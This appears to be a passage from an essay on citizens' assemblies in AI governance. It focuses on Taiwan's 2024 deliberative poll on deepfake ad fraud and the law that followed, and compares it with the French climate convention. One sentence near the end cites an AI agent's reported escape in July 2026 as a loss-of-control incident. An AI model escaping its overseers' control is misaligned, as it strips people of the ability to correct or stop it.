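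The funding proposal may reflect existing trust in universities rather than the lecturer's influence. Universities were the most trusted developers of AI in the survey, with 57% of respondents expressing high trust in them, compared with 10% for technology companies.

The usual remedy is to have opponents check each other's work. Experts from both parties vetted the briefing papers for America in One Room, and participants questioned panels of specialists who disagreed. For an assembly on AI, this would mean asking someone like Soares and someone like Bareis to approve the same briefing. If they couldn't agree on one, the organisers could print both versions, which would at least show members where the two disagree. Letting members call their own witnesses would also help, although people can't easily ask for an expert on a problem they haven't heard of.

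The other common objection is that assemblies are slow. Selecting the Swiss members by letter and questionnaire took months. They finished on 16 November 2025, and their report came out in February 2026. An assembly that took as long to advise on a particular AI model might report after the company had replaced it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, replies that a panel can reconvene very quickly. That is true of a standing assembly like the one proposed in Edinburgh, whose members would already know the basics. But members who stay for years turn into insiders, so some would have to be replaced regularly, and the new members would need the introductory lectures.

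Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that AI now makes it possible to gather and combine public opinion on a scale that used to be out of reach. A government could use this to learn overnight what a million people think, but those people wouldn't get the four days of thinking that make an assembly different from a poll.

The objection about pace is weaker for the tasks that Xiyue recommends. New models every few months can make a technical standard obsolete, but they don't change how people weigh a cure for cancer against a small chance of disaster, so an assembly's answer to that question should remain useful for years.

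Assemblies could also make decisions that nobody now makes collectively. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would decide whether a company may use the public's data, for instance to train a generative AI model, and on what conditions. At present each person clicks a button on a notice they haven't read, and often nobody asks them about later uses of the same data. The proposal hasn't been tried, but it would give an assembly the power to refuse, which the Swiss members didn't have.

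For other questions, campaigners try to attach an assembly to an institution that is already making decisions. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, sets out five ways to do this in a report that The Living Library summarises. They include having citizens review scientific reports on AI and the summits at which governments discuss it, and adding AI to assemblies on other subjects. The European Commission has done something similar to the second by making AI one of several topics for a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens on the resilience of democracy. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the panel delivered its 23 recommendations to a vice-president of the Commission, and that the Commission has said they will inform its work. That is a weaker commitment than a vote in parliament, but it gives the recommendations a named recipient.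 Taiwan's 2024 deliberation on deepfake fraud also had one, and a law followed within months.

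## Taiwan's 2024 deliberation on deepfake fraud and the law that followed

In early 2024 Taiwan had a serious problem with online advertisements in which scammers used AI to impersonate famous people. At the request of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, 447 citizens met online on the afternoon of 23 March to discuss how large platforms should handle AI and false information. Less than four months later, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to check who was paying for advertisements and remove fraudulent ones. Statements made that March by Audrey Tang, the digital minister until May, show that the ministry had already planned much of the law, although Tang often presents it as the citizens' work.

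### An afternoon in 44 online rooms

National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event, a deliberative poll, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* gives the official account. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers from 111, a number reserved for the government, so that people could tell the invitation was not a scam. They received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. Four days after the event, Tang told visitors that the organisers had chosen about 600 people and that about 500 had turned up (archive.tw's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* (2024)). *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 447 people attended both sessions and that 436 of them completed the surveys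 before and after.

The organisers matched participants to Taiwan's population by gender, age and region, and Tang calls them statistically representative. But 88% had been to college or university, and about 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with 54% of Taiwanese workers. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in digital jobs. People with little education or online experience were the most likely to be missing, and they may also have the most trouble spotting a convincing fake.

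Each group had about ten members and no human chair. Stanford's software gave people turns to speak, encouraged quieter members and transcribed the conversation as it happened. Participants watched two short videos and had a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Each group sent two questions to a panel of academics.

One of the four topics was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", to help users maintain it and to raise standards for it. None of the policy questions in the ministry's published results mentions fraudulent advertisements, compensation for victims or penalties for platforms that ignore the law. The participants may well have discussed all of these, since deepfakes were in the introductory video, but the survey did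 not measure their views on them.

### What the participants supported

Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion, rather than taking a final vote on a set of proposals. The ministry counted a score of six or more as support.

| Policy | Support afterwards | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Users must label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms must use technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
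| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| An independent citizens' group oversees fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Support for most of the measures fell a little, so the discussion did not create the demand for regulation. But most of that support remained after an afternoon of counterarguments, which should reassure a legislator more than an ordinary poll would. Support for disclosing algorithms fell sharply, which suggests that people were willing to change their minds when they heard a good objection.

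The questions also made it easy to agree with everything. After the discussion, 85.3% thought platforms should bear the primary responsibility for improving information integrity and 86.2% thought the government should, so many people must have said yes to both.

Tang's accounts of the results have become more specific over time. On 9 May 2024 the ministry told British officials about three areas of consensus: regulating AI harms, better detection of deceptive content, and standards for evaluating platforms (archive.tw's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024)). In later talks, Tang describes three ideas from individual groups. The first is that platforms should mark an advertisement as a probable scam unless a verified person has digitally signed it. The second is that if someone loses $7 million to an unsigned advertisement, the platform should owe them the full amount. The third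 is that the government should slow down connections to foreign platforms that ignore the rules.

Tang's use of the 85% figure has also changed. In May 2024 Tang used it for both agreement with the suggestions and acceptance of a somewhat more powerful state. More recently, Tang has said that over 85% were happy with the bundle of policies and the other 15% could live with it. The official results contain no question about a bundle. The three ideas may still have come from the groups' conversations, which officials read when they drafted the bill, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 44 groups would have backed them.

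### The path to the law

The government was already working on most of this before the citizens met. On 7 March an opposition lawmaker, Lu Ming-che, complained that the ministry had failed to curb fraud, which had risen from about 29,500 cases in 2022 to 38,000 in 2023. The Taipei Times (2024) reports that Tang blamed generative AI and urged the legislature to pass amendments on electronic signatures. The economics ministry had agreed to hand over its authority to regulate large advertising platforms.

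On 21 March, two days before the event, Tang told a visiting American delegation that platforms would have to verify all advertisers that year, as Facebook already did for political ones. Tang also said that a platform that knowingly ran an investment scam was already liable for the victim's loss. The plan was to use the citizens' views to get an anti-fraud law passed as soon as possible, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*.

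After the event, the steps were:

- **17 April:** the ministry met Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They described their tools for labelling and detecting AI content, and Meta and OpenAI provisionally agreed to submit language models for testing.
- **9 May:** the Cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill. As Chin, in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*, reports, it required foreign platforms to appoint a representative in Taiwan and allowed the government to limit their bandwidth or block them for severe breaches. The bill also made platforms verify and disclose advertisers' identities (ECCT's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024)).
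- **12 July:** the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, according to Chung (2024), in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. It took effect about three weeks later.
- **1 January 2025:** the duties to verify and disclose advertisers' identities began.

The table below compares the proposals with the law, as described in Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Tang attributes the first three proposals to the groups, and the others come from the ministry's survey.

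| Proposal | Before the event | In the law |
|---|---|---|
| Mark unsigned advertisements as probable scams | Ministry planned to require digital signatures | Identity checks, by signature or other means such as a one-time password; no scam label |
| Make platforms liable for victims' losses | Already law for investment scams | Yes, if the platform fails in duties such as removing a reported advertisement within 24 hours |
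| Slow down platforms that refuse to comply | Government could block whole domains | Yes, for serious or persistent violations |
| Label AI-generated content | Companies had promised some labelling | Only for a person's likeness in an advertisement |
| Fine platforms that misuse AI | – | Fines for breaking the anti-fraud rules only |
| Suspend AI systems pending review | – | No |
| Disclose algorithms | – | No; an annual report on removed advertisements and suspended accounts |
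| Citizens' oversight of fact-checking | – | No |

The 24-hour deadline also had a precedent in a securities law. The Taipei Times article *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* describes that earlier rule, which covered fake investment advertisements that used the names of people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

### How much credit the citizens deserve

Slowing down connections is the idea most likely to have come from the citizens. Tang attributes it to a particular group and does not mention it in the statements from the days around the event, and it appeared in the Cabinet's bill 47 days later. The evidence that the citizens added liability is much weaker. Tang credits a group with realising that platforms would simply pay a fine and should be liable for losses instead, but Tang had made the same argument to the American visitors two days before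 that group met.

A draft of the bill from mid-March would largely settle how much the citizens contributed to its text. If the draft already had bandwidth limits, they probably contributed little. If it didn't, Tang's account would be much more convincing.

The event may also have made the law easier to pass. Legislators had asked whether people trusted the ministry to hold companies like Facebook to account, so the organisers surveyed participants about it. Trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%. There seems to have been no control group, and people may have become more trusting simply because the ministry had listened to them for an afternoon. Even so, the minister could use the figure to answer the legislators' question.

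The law probably did not depend on the deliberation. All three main parties had endorsed the electronic signature amendments, and the opposition was attacking the ministry for doing too little about fraud. Tang has said that the ideas became law within two months, but the anti-fraud act took 111 days. The legislature amended the signature law at the end of April, and the changes took effect in May, but it already had that bill in March. The citizens probably strengthened the case for a law that would have passed anyway, and may have added one of its penalties.

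### How the law has worked

The ministry first used its new powers against Meta in May 2025. It fined the company NT$1 million (about US$34,000), or NT$500,000 for each of two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had made and paid for them (Taipei Times, 2025). Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* cites a magazine's estimate that scams of all kinds were costing Taiwanese victims NT$400 million a day, so the fine equalled less than four minutes of losses. Later penalties were larger, and Tang puts the total for Facebook at nearly NT$20 million.

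Local officials also worked on enforcement. From May 2025, Taipei's city government sent Meta paper notices every day or two about fraudulent advertisements. In June and July, it reported to the Ministry of Digital Affairs that Meta had missed the 24-hour deadline, and asked the ministry to fine the company.

Tang says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved". Tang attributes the figure only to official sources, and without knowing what they counted, we can't tell whether people lost less money. Scammers who can no longer buy advertisements may send private messages instead.

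The Ministry of Digital Affairs gave a less positive account in September 2026. It described criminals who use AI to mass-produce fraudulent content and keep changing accounts, and it wanted platforms to add warnings to private messages and friend requests. Meta reported removing 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or roughly 380,000 a month. Meta may have become better at catching them, scammers may have been posting more, or both. The count also includes the four months before the law passed.

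The legislature amended the act in January 2026 but left the rules on advertising platforms unchanged. The list of changes in the official text, Office of the President's *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例* (2026), does not include those articles.

### Why Taiwan could move quickly

The ministry that commissioned the poll was also helping to prepare the bill, so it was interested in the results and could use them. The Swiss assembly had to look for someone to use its results after it had finished.

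People also knew the harm first-hand. Lu told the legislature that about 60% of Taiwanese received a scam call or saw a fraudulent ad at least once a week. Legislators were targets too, because scammers impersonate well-known people. Tang told the British officials that more detailed discussion would not have made this process more legitimate, because people already felt the harm.

The ministry had already asked something like "What should we do about AI?" in open-ended consultations in 2023. Those helped to identify false information as a priority, so the 2024 poll could concentrate on what platforms should do about it. Tang had learned from earlier consultations to avoid grand questions. When Taiwan debated Uber, for instance, the organisers asked how people felt about someone without a professional licence charging to drive strangers to work, rather than asking about the sharing economy.

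The law also passed more easily because hardly anyone defends scammers and foreign companies bore most of the cost of the new rules. It is harder for a government to get citizens to accept higher taxes or fewer flights, as France found.

### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

President Emmanuel Macron set up the convention after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could, in a spirit of social justice, cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations.

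The members produced 149 proposals. Within days Macron rejected three: a 4% tax on large dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. The convention had wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected far fewer routes.

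The government said it was carrying out about 100 of the proposals in whole or in part. The environmental news site Reporterre counted in 2021 that the government had adopted 10% unchanged, modified 37% and rejected 53%. The figures differ mainly because the two sides defined adoption differently. The ban on short flights, for example, counts as adopted only if a ban without the four-hour limit is enough. Counting Reporterre's modified proposals as adopted raises its figure from 10% to 47%. Reaching the government's figure of about two-thirds also requires counting measures that Reporterre considered too weak or too different.

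Both counts give every proposal equal weight, although a public information campaign and a rule requiring people to insulate their homes have very different effects on emissions. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10, and 2.5 for whether it would bring France close to the target.

France looks like a failure compared with Taiwan partly because it kept better records. The French convention published all 149 proposals before the government responded, so anyone could check what happened to each one. Tang's claim that all three ideas became law relies on a list that appears only in later accounts. Taiwan's score would be much lower if the count included suspending AI systems and citizens' oversight of fact-checking.

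### How governments choose what to adopt

In *Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), the political scientists Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain. A proposal was less likely to be carried out if it was expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely if it had support inside the local government. The design of the exercise also mattered, but less than these factors.

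Taiwan's successful proposals fit that pattern closely. They cost the state little, extended policies it already had and had the minister's support. A high adoption rate can therefore mean that citizens mostly agreed with the government, so it is a poor measure of their influence. To measure influence, researchers have to record the government's plans before the deliberation and look for where it later departed from them.

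Governments can legitimately choose among recommendations, since elected politicians have to pay for policies and make them fit with other laws, and 150 or 447 citizens can get things wrong. It becomes a problem when a government uses the proposals it liked as evidence of public support and doesn't mention the rest. Sometimes a government acts on none of the proposals. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024), which Tang co-wrote, observes that online deliberations are too often one-off experiments, in some cases because institutions lack the will or capacity to act on them.

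### Would this work for a risk nobody has experienced?

The best argument against using Taiwan as a model for AI risk is that it acted quickly mostly because the fraud had victims. They gave the police cases to count, the opposition a reason to complain, and legislators a personal interest. Victims also make it possible to correct mistakes, because a ministry can see which scams get past a new rule and change the rule. If people lost control of an advanced AI system, there might be no chance to amend the law afterwards. Liability would also be of little use, since a company can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

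Even Taiwan's process seems to favour harms that people already know. Tang recalls that AI optimists and pessimists at an earlier discussion largely agreed to deal with information integrity first, because a society that can't coordinate can't tackle anything else. That order is sensible, but it postpones dealing with the less familiar danger.

The best argument in favour is that a society shouldn't wait for victims before acting on an irreversible harm, so it needs another way to decide. Citizens don't need to have lived through a disaster to say how much risk they would accept, who should prove that a system is safe, or when a government may switch it off. Tang compares platform liability to the control of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Taiwan acted on fraud that already had victims, but governments limited those chemicals in response to scientific measurements. They agreed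 to the limits in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica and long before most of the skin cancers they feared could have occurred.

The ozone case partly supports the second argument, but governments then had a measurement of the problem and a short list of chemicals to restrict. For loss of control of AI, they have incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agent in July 2026, and experts disagree about what these imply. Taiwan's way of recruiting and questioning people would work for this subject, but a law probably would not follow as quickly unless a ministry already had a bill and wanted to pass it.

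### What a duty to respond adds

A government can easily ignore an assembly's report on a future risk when there are no victims to keep up the pressure. A duty to respond makes this harder, because a law or formal commitment requires a named authority to answer each recommendation in public by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal. Taiwan already has a similar rule for petitions, which requires a ministry to answer any that gets 5,000 signatures on the government's Join platform.

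The German-speaking community in eastern Belgium has applied the idea to citizens' assemblies since 2019. Its parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations, and the politicians responsible must justify any they reject. Macron promised far more, but his promise had no legal force and left unclear who would decide whether a weakened proposal still counted as unfiltered.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out levels of power that an authority can give to a deliberation like Taiwan's. At the lowest level, citizens give advice, which the authority can use as it likes. At the next, their decision takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it through an agreed procedure. Above that, their decision is binding. Taiwan's poll was at the lowest level, and it would have stayed there even if the ministry had been required to respond, because the ministry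 could still have rejected every recommendation.

The ministry would have had to explain its decisions, however. For example, more than four in five participants wanted AI systems that broke the standards to be suspended until they passed a review. The ministry may have had a good reason to leave this proposal out of an anti-fraud law, and a written answer would have let the participants, journalists and opposition lawmakers judge that reason. The answers would also have produced the complete list missing from Tang's account.

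Officials can meet such a duty with vague replies, so it works better if the members can reconvene and question them. The duty also doesn't correct a badly chosen question, since a government has to answer only the recommendations it receives. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that at higher levels an event, such as a company's plan to release a new model, could start a process automatically. They also warn against making the decisions of a weak process binding. A group in which 88% of members have been to college is representative enough to deserve a minister's reply, but it would need to match Taiwan's population more closely before it could overrule a minister.
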